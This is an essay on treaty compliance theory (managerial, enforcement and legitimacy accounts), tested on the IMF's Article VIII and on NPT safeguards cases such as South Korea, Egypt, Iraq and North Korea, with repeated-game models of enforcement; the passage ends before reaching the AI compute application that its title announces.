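# Why states comply with international regimes: management, enforcement and legitimacy, tested on nuclear nonproliferation and applied to AI compute

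## What compliance with a treaty means, and why a good record proves little

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law on those that ratify it. When Simmons (2010) reviewed the research on whether governments keep treaties, in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, about 3,000 treaties among several states and 27,000 between pairs of states were in effect. No court or police force can make an unwilling state obey most of these treaties. Yet governments seem to keep most of their promises, and scholars of law and politics have three main explanations. Managerial theorists hold that governments usually mean to keep their word, and that breaches come from unclear rules, weak administration or changed circumstances. Enforcement theorists hold that governments comply when they expect to lose more than they gain by cheating. Legitimacy theorists add that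 governments comply partly because they accept a rule, or the body that made it, as rightful.

A negotiator who believes the managerial account will ask for technical help and a forum for settling disputes, while one who believes the enforcement account will ask for inspectors and penalties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which most states resent in part and nearly all obey, has a long record against which to test all three accounts. The question of why states comply now also arises for artificial intelligence, because some proposals would have states limit compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

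### Compliance, implementation, effectiveness, depth

Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason for it. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, takes the idea from the political scientist Oran Young, who counted only a significant departure from the prescribed behaviour as a violation. A landlocked state with no ships complies with a whaling ban, and so does a whaling nation that scraps its fleet to obey it, though only the whaling nation has given anything up.

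Implementation means the domestic laws and regulations that a government adopts to comply with a treaty. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, an early statement of the managerial theory, use the example of a treaty that obliges states to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent. Because power companies and drivers produce the gas, a government that signs the treaty has to pass a law, write detailed rules and enforce them. It can pass the law and write the rules and still miss the target. The distinction between implementation and compliance is not always clear, since Chayes and Chayes are inclined to treat a state that has taken the formal steps as already "in compliance".

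A treaty is effective if it eases the problem that led states to write it. According to Chayes and Chayes, the parties to the International Whaling Convention complied fully with the quotas its commission set, but the whale population still crashed, because the quotas were too high. They still think compliance is worth studying as a fair first approximation to effectiveness, because states ordinarily write treaties that would help if followed.

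In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom added the concept of depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a government would have cut a tariff from 20 percent to 12 percent on its own. A treaty that requires a cut to 10 percent has a depth of two percentage points, even though the tariff falls by ten. Nobody observes what the government would have done without the treaty, so Downs and his co-authors suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend in the years before. They admit that both estimates are crude. Depth measures only what the treaty requires, and states may do less.

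A compliance record alone doesn't show how deep or effective a treaty is. The whaling quotas may have been shallow as well as useless, since the fleets might have caught about as many whales without them, but the compliance record would be the same either way.

### How good is the record?

The international lawyer Louis Henkin made the often-quoted claim that states respect the principles of international law with few exceptions and meet "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Chayes and Chayes side with Henkin, but they say that nobody, as far as they know, has supplied evidence for this claim, and they doubt that anyone easily could. Their example is Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of other neighbours, such as Turkey and Jordan. Its record could be counted as two breaches in four cases, or as two breaches against many thousands of peaceful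 days. A compliance rate needs a denominator, and Simmons notes that for standing treaty rules it is far from clear what the denominator would be. Compliance with rulings by a court or a trade panel is easier to count, but governments that are willing to make concessions are the most likely to submit to a ruling, so that sample is biased towards compliance.

Chayes and Chayes also argue that the realist claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, cannot be tested. Realists explain state conduct by power and interest, and once reputation and the goodwill of partners count as interests, any kept promise can be explained as self-interested. Chayes and Chayes therefore treat the realist claim and their own as background assumptions and choose between them by usefulness. They argue that assuming states tend to keep their word is more useful to someone trying to improve compliance.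 They are candid about this, but a general tendency to comply, once assumed, cannot also be the finding that supports the managerial theory.

The three theories have to explain why a state keeps a rule when breaking it would bring some advantage, which is a narrower matter than Henkin's remark covers. Such occasions may be rare. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious issue of whether to comply.

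### The orchestra and the selection problem

Even if the compliance record were as good as Henkin thought, it would prove little. Downs and colleagues use a story to explain why. A music teacher writes that budget cuts are ruining school orchestras. A sceptical school board member who voted for the cuts goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a neighbouring district that has kept its music budget, and counts the wrong notes. The orchestras in both districts make similarly few mistakes, although hers now rehearse 75 percent less. She concludes that rehearsals do nothing for the music and only enrich music teachers.

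Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break. A high rate of compliance without punishment therefore has two possible explanations. States might keep any treaty they wrote, with or without enforcement, or they might write only treaties that need little enforcement. If the second explanation is right, the good record doesn't show what would happen under a more demanding treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom favour the second explanation and support it with a model in which more demanding treaties need heavier punishment to survive.

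This is the selection problem, and it has two parts. States choose what goes into a treaty, so they can pick terms they would meet anyway. They also choose whether to join, so members may already have differed from outsiders before the treaty. The second part is easier to study with numbers, and one provision of international monetary law has become its standard test case.

### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

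Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can choose to accept Article VIII of its founding agreement, which forbids restrictions on current payments to foreigners. The authorities must then let people obtain the foreign currency they need to pay for imports or interest on foreign loans. Acceptance is permanent. Members that have not accepted may keep the restrictions they had when they joined. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes lapses, but it publishes data on which members restrict payments, so compliance is unusually easy to measure.

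Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, followed 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, about 3,100 country-years. In the raw figures, states that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of their years, and other states did so in 76 percent. Much of that gap could reflect healthier economies, so Simmons used a regression to control for factors including growth, the balance of payments, swings in export and import prices, and the time since a country last imposed restrictions. With these held constant, a country outside Article VIII had an estimated .87 probability of restricting payments, compared with .69 for a country in the same circumstances that had accepted it. The effect was largest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had lifted its restrictions, and had practically vanished by the sixth year. Simmons attributes the effect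 to reputation, because a government that has made a legal promise to the markets loses more by going back on it.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data with an analogy from medicine. Let sick and healthy people choose for themselves whether to take a new drug, then compare the health of those who took it with the health of those who did not. The comparison says nothing about the drug, because illness decided who took it. Something similar happens at the IMF, whose staff first press a country to remove its restrictions and generally urge it to accept Article VIII only afterwards. The data fit that picture. Among countries that eventually signed, the share restricting payments dropped from 70 percent to 31 percent beginning about four years before signature, and in those four years future signatories already behaved like members.

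Simmons had controlled for the factors she could measure. Von Stein worried about those nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to liberal economics. If the unmeasured factors that lead a state to sign are unrelated to those that lead it to restrict payments, an ordinary regression estimates the treaty's effect correctly. If the two are negatively correlated, so that whatever makes a government sign also makes it less likely to restrict, the regression overstates the treaty's effect. Von Stein estimated three equations together, one for who signs, one for whether signatories restrict and one for whether non-signatories do, and let the unmeasured factors correlate. Among signatories the correlation was about −.53. With that accounted for, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had liberalised and by almost nothing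 later. On this account, Article VIII mostly screens out governments that don't intend to comply, because joining takes enough effort to deter them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may clean up its policy before signing because of the promise it is about to make, in which case the early change is itself an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and found that countries behaved best in the year of signature and slipped afterwards, which is not what one would expect if they were trying to build a reputation. Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objection is stronger. When they removed only the correction for selection from von Stein's model, the first-year effect rose from 10 points to just 14 in their replication, so most of the gap with Simmons's figure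 came from other modelling choices, such as the treatment of time. They then paired countries that signed with countries that did not but had the same recent record of restrictions and similar economies. Signing lowered the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 points, with a margin of error from 4 to 43 points, though pairing cannot rule out unmeasured differences.

In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) later reanalysed the data, relaxing the statistical assumptions that critics had attacked in von Stein's approach. They found that signing cut signatories' risk of restrictions by about 6 points on average, and that the effect lasted a decade. They estimated that signing would have changed the risk nearly twice as much for the countries that stayed out, as one would expect if reluctant countries had screened themselves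 out. The best current reading seems to be that signing does constrain states, but considerably less than the raw comparison suggests. Even so, four teams of capable statisticians, studying one yes-or-no rule with thirty years of published data, have produced estimates ranging from 6 to 27 points. Most security treaties have much weaker evidence than this.

### The terms of the NPT

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It is an unequal regime, meaning that its rules allow some members to do what they forbid others to do. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Kutchesfahani (2018) counted 185 of them in *The NPT at 50*.

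The bargain rests on three promises. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. All parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five nuclear-weapon states. All parties also keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, with help from those that have the technology. Compliance is easier to judge for the more precise promises. A non-nuclear-weapon state that builds a bomb has clearly broken its promise. But the disarmament article, as Kutchesfahani points out, requires negotiations rather than results, sets no date, and does not specify who would verify disarmament or what would happen if it never came.

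Non-nuclear-weapon states must also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty itself contains no penalties. If the IAEA's board of governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute directs the board to report the breach to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's permanent members, and each holds a veto.

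Finally, a party may leave, but it must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and its reasons. North Korea, the only state to have withdrawn by 2018, gave notice in 1993 but suspended it. In 2003 it announced its exit with a single day's notice, and three years later it tested a nuclear weapon.

The nonproliferation treaty shows both halves of the selection problem. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have the bomb. North Korea left before it tested one. A count of treaty members with nuclear weapons therefore leaves out the states most likely to raise it. As for depth, President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 21 more countries might develop nuclear weapons within a decade, but by 2018 only nine states had them in all. The contrast makes the treaty look effective, but Kennedy's warning is a weak guide to what would have happened without it. Kutchesfahani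 credits the treaty with creating a norm and offers Switzerland as an example, which signed in 1969 but ratified only in 1977, when 99 other states had done so. Those dates are consistent with the norm persuading the Swiss government, but also with the government losing interest in the bomb for its own reasons and then joining. Telling these explanations apart across many countries requires statistical analysis.

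### What each theory predicts

Compliance is often consistent with all three theories, so breaches and returns to compliance are more informative, though the theories overlap there too. Managerial writers such as Chayes and Chayes recommend openness, but Downs and colleagues quote them as saying that a high chance of discovery deters a would-be violator by reducing the expected gain, which is enforcement reasoning. Enforcement theory also treats a damaged reputation as a penalty for violation, but Simmons observes that breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaking an ordinary political promise only if people widely believe that law creates a more serious obligation. Legitimacy theorists study that belief and how governments come to share it. The theories' expectations differ most when a state that is able to comply knowingly breaks a clear rule.

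| Theory | Who breaks the rule | When | What brings them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial | States with weak administrations, or with an honest but different reading of the text; deliberate cheats are rare | When the wording is ambiguous, when the duty takes money, skill or control over private firms, or when circumstances outrun the rule | Clarification, dispute settlement, technical and financial help, openness about what each party is doing |
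| Enforcement | States with much to gain from cheating and little to lose, whatever their administrative capacity | When the gain rises, or when detection or punishment becomes less likely; more often under deep treaties | Losses larger than the gain: retaliation, sanctions, the end of benefits, a damaged reputation |
| Legitimacy | States that see the rule, or the body applying it, as unfair, including some that could afford to comply | When others break their side of the bargain, or when the rule is applied selectively | Persuasion, pressure from peers whose approval counts, even-handed application, a revised bargain |

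## The managerial theory: breaches as confusion and incapacity

Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under-secretary of the US Air Force, set out the managerial theory in a 1993 article and developed it further in their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They give three reasons for assuming that states tend to keep their treaties: making decisions takes resources, treaties usually suit the states that write them, and governments feel obliged to obey the law.

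No government has enough analysts to keep recalculating whether each treaty still serves its interests, so it follows the rules until something important changes. Ministries also follow routines. According to Chayes and Chayes, an official who proposes to break a treaty outright has to make a strong case, so opponents usually argue about its wording instead.

Treaties tend to suit their members because no state has to sign one. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the State Department had to clear the American position with nine other government bodies, from the space agency to the budget office. The Chayeses add that long negotiations can change how a government sees its interests. They admit that strong states shape the result more than weak ones, and they suspect that when breaches become endemic, the original bargain ignored the interests of those who have to live under it.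 The selection problem also applies to the claim that treaties suit their members.

Chayes and Chayes use the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, to show that governments feel bound by treaties. They argue that a new Soviet defence system would have provoked some military countermove if there had been no treaty, but that building it in breach of the treaty would have damaged all aspects of relations for a long time. They also cite the enormous care that governments take over treaty texts as circumstantial evidence of a sense of duty, but a government that feared only retaliation would take the same care.

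### Ambiguity, incapacity and delay

If governments mostly mean to comply, most breaches need some explanation other than a decision to cheat. One explanation is that treaty language is ambiguous. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the periphery of the national territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. It is arguable whether that still counted as the periphery. The United States also tested the limits of an agreement. It had promised not to deliberately conceal anything from verification, but it covered missile silos with opaque shelters during construction. The Chayeses argue that longer texts don't solve the problem, because precise rules create loopholes.

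Another explanation for breaches is incapacity. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, but far fewer can regulate thousands of private firms. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of them. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the figures without help. Rich states also fail to control their firms. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to be strongest.

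Finally, some duties take years to carry out, and a state still working on them can look like a cheat if it is judged at a single point in time. Negotiators often allow for this by starting with light duties. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation in research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set a 50 percent cut in the main gases by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000 instead.

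Chayes and Chayes, who write as lawyers, treat these explanations as defences that a state can plead. If the plea succeeds, the state has not, strictly speaking, violated the treaty. Diplomats often treat the explanations this way too. But this approach makes it harder to test the claim that wilful violation is rare, because a state that cheats and convincingly pleads confusion is not counted as a violator.

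### The acceptable level of compliance

Chayes and Chayes judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is good enough to protect the interests it serves. They call this an acceptable level of compliance. Speed limits can be judged the same way. Drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and the police mostly leave them alone, but the limit still works if it keeps speeding within tolerable bounds.

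An economist would define the acceptable level of compliance as the point where one more dollar of enforcement buys one dollar's worth of extra compliance. The Chayeses reply that nobody can measure these costs or benefits, so the parties settle the level by political bargaining. It should be highest where states rely most heavily on one another's promises, as in security treaties.

Even security treaties survive some serious breaches. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and pointed it inland. Most observers regarded this as a deliberate violation of the ABM Treaty. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes argue that the United States was patient because one radar did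 not threaten the basic bargain, under which neither side would deploy missile defences. Governments worried more about Japan's possible exemption from the 1989 ban on the ivory trade. The exemption would have been lawful, but the ban might have collapsed if such a large buyer had stayed out.

### Reports, inspections, help and hard questions

Managerial enforcement begins with reporting. Each government says what it has done, and the treaty's staff look for gaps. Governments are bad at reporting, and the Chayeses regard most of their lapses as technical. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), a think tank, found in an IAEA report that Brazil had filed more than 180 nuclear accounting reports over forty days late, 18 percent of those it owed. Thailand was late with sixteen, or 81 percent. Syria was late with just two, the only two it owed, yet the IAEA's board had reported it to the Security Council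 in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, so lateness is a poor guide to danger.

Verification comes next, and it works best when negotiators write rules that are easy to check. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and results were poor. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that ballast water never mixed with oil. Shipping authorities could easily monitor this rule, and Chayes and Chayes report that compliance was close to 100 percent.

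If inspectors find a discrepancy, the remedy depends on the cause. A dispute about wording can go to a body with authority to interpret the treaty, such as the governing board of the IMF. A state that lacks money or skill can receive help. The Montreal Protocol was the first treaty to promise developing countries significant funding for the extra costs of complying.

All these steps are part of what the Chayeses call jawboning, sustained pressure on a state to justify its conduct. Other governments and the treaty's staff examine each excuse. They clarify the rule for a state that claims not to understand it and offer help to one that claims to be unable to follow it. When no excuse is left, the state has to conform or openly defy the rule, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful government. The Chayeses think this matters because sovereignty now consists in "membership in reasonably good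 standing" of international regimes (quoted from their book in Perez 1996, *Who Killed Sovereignty*). They count Krasnoyarsk as a success for this method. But Washington had also made progress on future arms agreements depend on the radar, so Moscow was under more pressure than embarrassment alone.

### The case against sanctions

In *The New Sovereignty*, the Chayeses argue that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, that governments rarely use those they have, and that sanctions usually fail anyway. Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them. They generally need a great power to lead them, and great powers seldom do, so the penalties fall on some violators and not others, which makes sanctions look illegitimate.

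The NPT fits much of this description, since its text contains no penalties and each nuclear-weapon state has a Security Council veto. The claim that pressure rarely works is harder to accept, because Chayes and Chayes give examples of it working. Japan joined a pause in whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions, and in the 1970s American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese plans for plants that could have separated plutonium for bombs. The Chayeses do leave room for coercion in what they call egregious cases, and the safeguards record contains both these and ordinary cases.

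### South Korea and Egypt

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel and must be chemically separated from it. Non-nuclear-weapon states may enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes if they report the material and the plants to the IAEA.

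South Korea had done both without reporting them, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). In 1982 scientists in Seoul dissolved a small irradiated fuel assembly and tried to separate its plutonium, about 0.7 grams. South Korea later told the agency that it had discarded the assembly without irradiating it. In 2000 scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute used lasers to enrich uranium to an average of 10 percent, with a peak of 77 percent, but they enriched only 200 milligrams, and a bomb would take many kilograms.

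The way these experiments came to light fits the managerial theory less well than the small quantities do. IAEA samples from Seoul contained traces of plutonium in 1997, but when the agency asked about them in 1999, South Korea admitted nothing. It twice refused inspectors a visit to the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003, and insisted that the laser programme used no nuclear material. It acknowledged the plutonium experiment only in March 2004 and the laser enrichment that August.

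The South Korean government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* supports this claim for the laser work. It reports that the research institute told its ministry only in June 2004 and had apparently thought the quantity small enough to hide. If so, the state broke its word because it didn't control its laboratories, which is a failure of capacity, though the scientists' concealment was deliberate. Perez notes that the Chayeses want international organisations to shield domestic specialist agencies from control by foreign-policy officials, because they trust the specialists to favour compliance. The South Korean case counts against this remedy, since the specialists there seem to have hidden the breach.

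In November 2004 the IAEA's board called South Korea's failure to report a matter of "serious concern". The board also noted that the quantities were not significant, welcomed the country's cooperation and asked for further reports (IAEA 2004). It imposed no penalty and did not refer the case to the Security Council. Inspectors visited the sites, interviewed scientists and sealed equipment. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported that the agency closed the matter in June 2008, having found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

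Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) is harsher, arguing that enrichment so close to bomb grade suggests somebody wanted the ability to make a weapon. The public evidence doesn't settle what the scientists intended. But South Korea opened its laboratories after disclosing the work, and the managerial response ended with a clean finding.

Egypt's failures look more like neglect. The agency began asking questions in September 2004, after it read publications by current and former officials of Egypt's atomic energy authority. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Egypt's Reporting Failures 'Matter of Concern'*, the director general told the board in February 2005 that Egypt had left 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound and 3 kilograms of uranium metal out of its first declaration in 1982. It had also failed to declare a pilot plant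 that it began building for separation experiments but never completed. Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its duties, as the managerial theory would predict. The agency found no sign of a weapons programme, and the board again made no referral.

Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, recounts that more unreported material turned up later, some of it in a nationwide search that Egypt began after October 2006. Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium whose source they could not identify, but the agency declared the original issues closed in its report for 2008. Egypt's regulator had told the agency in 2004 that it lacked the authority to control all nuclear material in the country, a clear case of incapacity. Goldschmidt, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, saw no grounds for concluding that Egypt had deliberately evaded its obligations. He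 instead criticized the agency, which he thought was reluctant to report its findings fully and promptly.

Lenient handling caused problems elsewhere. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, another article from 2009, Goldschmidt complained that the meaning of "non-compliance" was still disputed after more than 35 years, and that Iran had exploited the agency's inconsistent reporting of violations.

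### Repairing the rules: the Additional Protocol and Resolution 1540

Under the original safeguards agreements, inspectors spent most of their time checking declared material at declared sites. Iraq showed how little these checks could reveal. In response, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary supplement to these agreements. States that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear work, including some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors also gain wider authority to investigate both declared and undeclared facilities, according to the Arms Control Association.

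This is a managerial remedy because it leaves less room for honest misunderstanding and makes concealment harder. South Korea provides the best evidence that it works. Its protocol came into force in February 2004, inspectors entered the laser centre the next month, and South Korea disclosed the enrichment experiments with the first declaration that the protocol required. The board cited the case as proof that the protocol was useful. Egypt had no such protocol, and Goldschmidt recommended that it adopt one to reassure other states. The weakness is that a state with something to hide can decline to sign, and several states have refused for other reasons.

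Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, addresses weak national laws. It obliges every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and to control exports of related materials. The Council recognised that some governments would need help drafting these laws and training customs officers. It invited other states to help, and one of its committees passes on the requests. The Chayeses' argument about capacity applies to the resolution, but their argument that states consent only to rules that suit them does not, because most states had no vote on it.

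### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had accepted safeguards. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme there after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, part of it close to the research sites that the IAEA had been visiting. None of the managerial defences applies, because the rule was clear, Iraq could have kept it by doing nothing, and its effort to hide the programme shows that Iraqi officials understood the rule.

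In 1993, Chayes and Chayes suggested that Iraq's repeated retreats in confrontations with inspectors may be another success for jawboning. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under a trade embargo, so its retreats are weak evidence that persuasion works.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until 1992, about five years late. The Chayeses took its eventual acceptance of inspectors as a sign that even the most isolated state could not entirely resist pressure to conform. Within months of the agreement taking effect, inspectors had evidence that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. North Korea responded to the IAEA's request to inspect two suspect sites by giving notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal hours before it was due to take effect.

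The United States then tried a bargain that was managerial in form. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle the reactors best suited to producing plutonium. In return it would receive two reactors of a less dangerous type, with a target date of 2003, and other energy until then. Full inspection of its past activities could wait, but North Korea would not get the sensitive reactor parts until it had complied. Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, defended the delay by arguing that the evidence would still be there later, while stopping plutonium production was urgent. The deal applied the managerial idea of an acceptable level of compliance. Perez concludes that governments combined management with the older legal approach of insisting on performance, and that neither alone describes what happened.

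The freeze on plutonium held for about eight years, a real achievement. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the arrangement collapsed. That December North Korea ended all IAEA verification, according to an agency statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. A month later it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Two decades later, Hiroshima for Peace recorded that North Korea was still refusing inspectors.

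### When one breach may be the one that matters

Suppose that 99 of every 100 breaches are late paperwork or laboratory carelessness and the other is a bomb programme. Managerial methods could resolve the 99 and the regime might still fail. A speed limit can work despite a few reckless drivers because each does limited harm, but one new nuclear arsenal can alarm a whole region. The proportion of breaches that are innocent is therefore little help in deciding how to design a treaty of this kind.

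The Chayeses have part of an answer. They expect stricter standards where the stakes are higher, and they note that governments have dealt severely with signs of cheating on the NPT. They also claim that persistent questioning separates honest failures from deliberate ones. The safeguards cases partly support this. In early 2003 South Korea was denying everything and turning inspectors away, much as a determined cheat would, and its conduct distinguished it from North Korea only once the questions became hard to avoid. But exposing a deliberate violator doesn't stop it, and for that the Chayeses fall back on coercion.

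Their stronger reply is that openness deters, so routine reporting and inspection may prevent breaches without anyone noticing. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, observes that virtually every way of securing compliance, whether by management or enforcement, needs information about who is complying. She adds that mere suspicion can damage a state enough to have some deterrent effect. On this view, inspectors need not catch every cheat as long as governments fear being caught.

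How much a government has to fear from a breach depends on the chance of discovery and the consequences, and the record on both is discouraging. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, credits the agency with detecting only one of the violations under review, North Korea's, and doubts that safeguards can trigger a response quickly enough once a state diverts material to a weapons programme. The Additional Protocol has improved the odds of detection where it applies. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) examined cases including Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria and found that none had followed the procedure in the agency's statute and safeguards agreements. Findlay thinks flexible statecraft worked better than a fixed formula would have. That flexibility also lets a government considering a breach hope for lenient treatment. Inspectors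 detected North Korea's false accounting in the first year of inspections, but it still tested a bomb fourteen years later.

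## The enforcement theory: compliance as fear of losses

Enforcement theorists focus on governments that might keep cheating even after inspectors have caught them and they have run out of excuses. They expect such a government to comply only if it would lose more by cheating than it would gain. No world government exists to impose that loss, so Posner and Sykes reason in *Economic Foundations of International Law* that international law has to enforce itself, meaning each state must believe that others will retaliate if it cheats.

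### The repeated game

The basic model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Suppose two countries have agreed to lower their tariffs, and each gets 3 a year if both keep the agreement and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A government that expects its partner to comply can get 5 instead of 3 by cheating. If it expects its partner to cheat, it can get 1 instead of 0 by cheating too. Cheating is better either way, so both cheat and both end up with 1.

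Repeating the game can change the outcome. Suppose a country answers a single violation by abandoning the agreement for good, which game theorists call the grim strategy. The other country then gains 2 by cheating in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Governments care less about later years, and the discount factor δ measures how much less. With δ = 0.95, a loss next year counts for 95 percent of the same loss today, and a loss the year after for about 90 percent. The series 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … adds up to 19, so cheating gains 2 and loses 2 × 19 = 38, and the agreement holds. In this example, it holds whenever both governments have a δ of at least 0.5.

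Tit-for-tat is a gentler strategy, in which a state starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, warns against taking such strategies too literally. States don't have to answer overfishing with more overfishing. They can fine the violator, withdraw part of a diplomatic mission or stop negotiating about something else, as long as the penalty is large enough to deter the violator. The more the violator stands to gain, the larger the penalty must be. Preventing a breach that saves a government 20 million dollars in pollution controls takes a larger threat than preventing one that saves it 2 million. A penalty that only compensates the victim may be too small, because the violator can gain more than the victim loses.

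### Retaliation, reputation and sanctions

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the law professor Andrew Guzman argues that selfish states would often obey international law even if they didn't value it for its own sake. In Thompson's summary, the theory rests on reciprocity, retaliation and reputation.

Reciprocity means answering a breach in kind. If one country raises its tariffs, its partner raises its own. This works well between two states that exchange the same thing, but poorly for a treaty whose benefits nobody can withhold. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) gives the example of the treaty that created that court, and argues that none of Guzman's three mechanisms really applies to it. Guzman uses "retaliation" to mean punishment by other states that can go beyond the treaty itself, such as economic sanctions. States that the breach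 did not harm can join in.

Reputation is harder to define. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, tries to explain how a state gains or loses it. A good reputation is valuable because other governments will concede more in return for a promise they believe. They judge a state by whether it keeps promises when doing so means a loss. Suppose, to put illustrative numbers on Guzman's model, they expect a well-regarded state to accept a loss of up to 10 to keep a promise, and a badly regarded state a loss of up to 4. If keeping a promise means a loss of 7, the well-regarded state damages its reputation by breaking it, and the badly regarded state improves its reputation by keeping it. A state earns no credit for keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice, as Iceland would if it signed a treaty not to invade Lesotho. If compliance would mean a loss of 15, everyone expects a breach,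 so a state that breaches loses no standing.

That last case is a problem for the idea that reputation can sustain a security treaty, because reputation stops working when the temptation to break the treaty is very large. Guzman accepts that other interests outweigh the law more often in national security than in trade. A law review article, *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, suggests that a breach may mark the violator as a threat, and not only as an unreliable partner for future treaties. This further loss of reputation could matter more in security affairs.

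Guzman's 2006 essay replied to Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, whose book *The Limits of International Law* (2005) gives a more sceptical version of the theory. Like Guzman, they assume rational, self-interested states, and they leave out any preference for obeying the law. They think treaties between two states can work but doubt that a treaty can solve a genuine collective action problem among many. They grant that governments care about their reputations, but they argue that a state may have a good reputation in trade and a bad one on the environment, that it may have other reputations to protect, and that some treaties are obsolete. They also think reputation has trouble explaining why states keep some treaties better than others.

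Guzman answers that reputation only has to change a state's decision in some cases. Separate reputations might even help, because a government that values its reputation in trade will guard it more carefully if only its trade record affects it, though it will then have less reason to keep its environmental promises. In a longer review, *The Promise of International Law*, he argues that there is no theoretical reason to think the law ineffective among many states. This seems right, but it leaves open how large the effect of reputation is, and Guzman himself calls the present understanding of reputation "primitive". The studies of the IMF's Article VIII disagree about the size of the effect, and they concern foreign exchange, not weapons.

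### Why deeper treaties need harsher punishment

Downs and colleagues used the repeated game to compare shallow treaties with deep ones. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty, but they can agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, both return to 100 percent for a set number of periods. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut. Larger cuts need longer punishment, and even endless punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than 37.19 percent.

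The reason is that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Without a treaty, each government has already chosen the tariff it likes best, given what the other charges. It therefore loses almost nothing by giving up the first few points, and it gains a good deal from the other country's cut. The further its own tariff falls, the more it would gain by raising it again. In the utility function that Downs and his co-authors set out in an appendix, the one-period gain from cheating is proportional to the square of the cut, while the benefit of the treaty is at first roughly proportional to the cut itself. Doubling a small cut therefore roughly doubles the benefit but quadruples the temptation.

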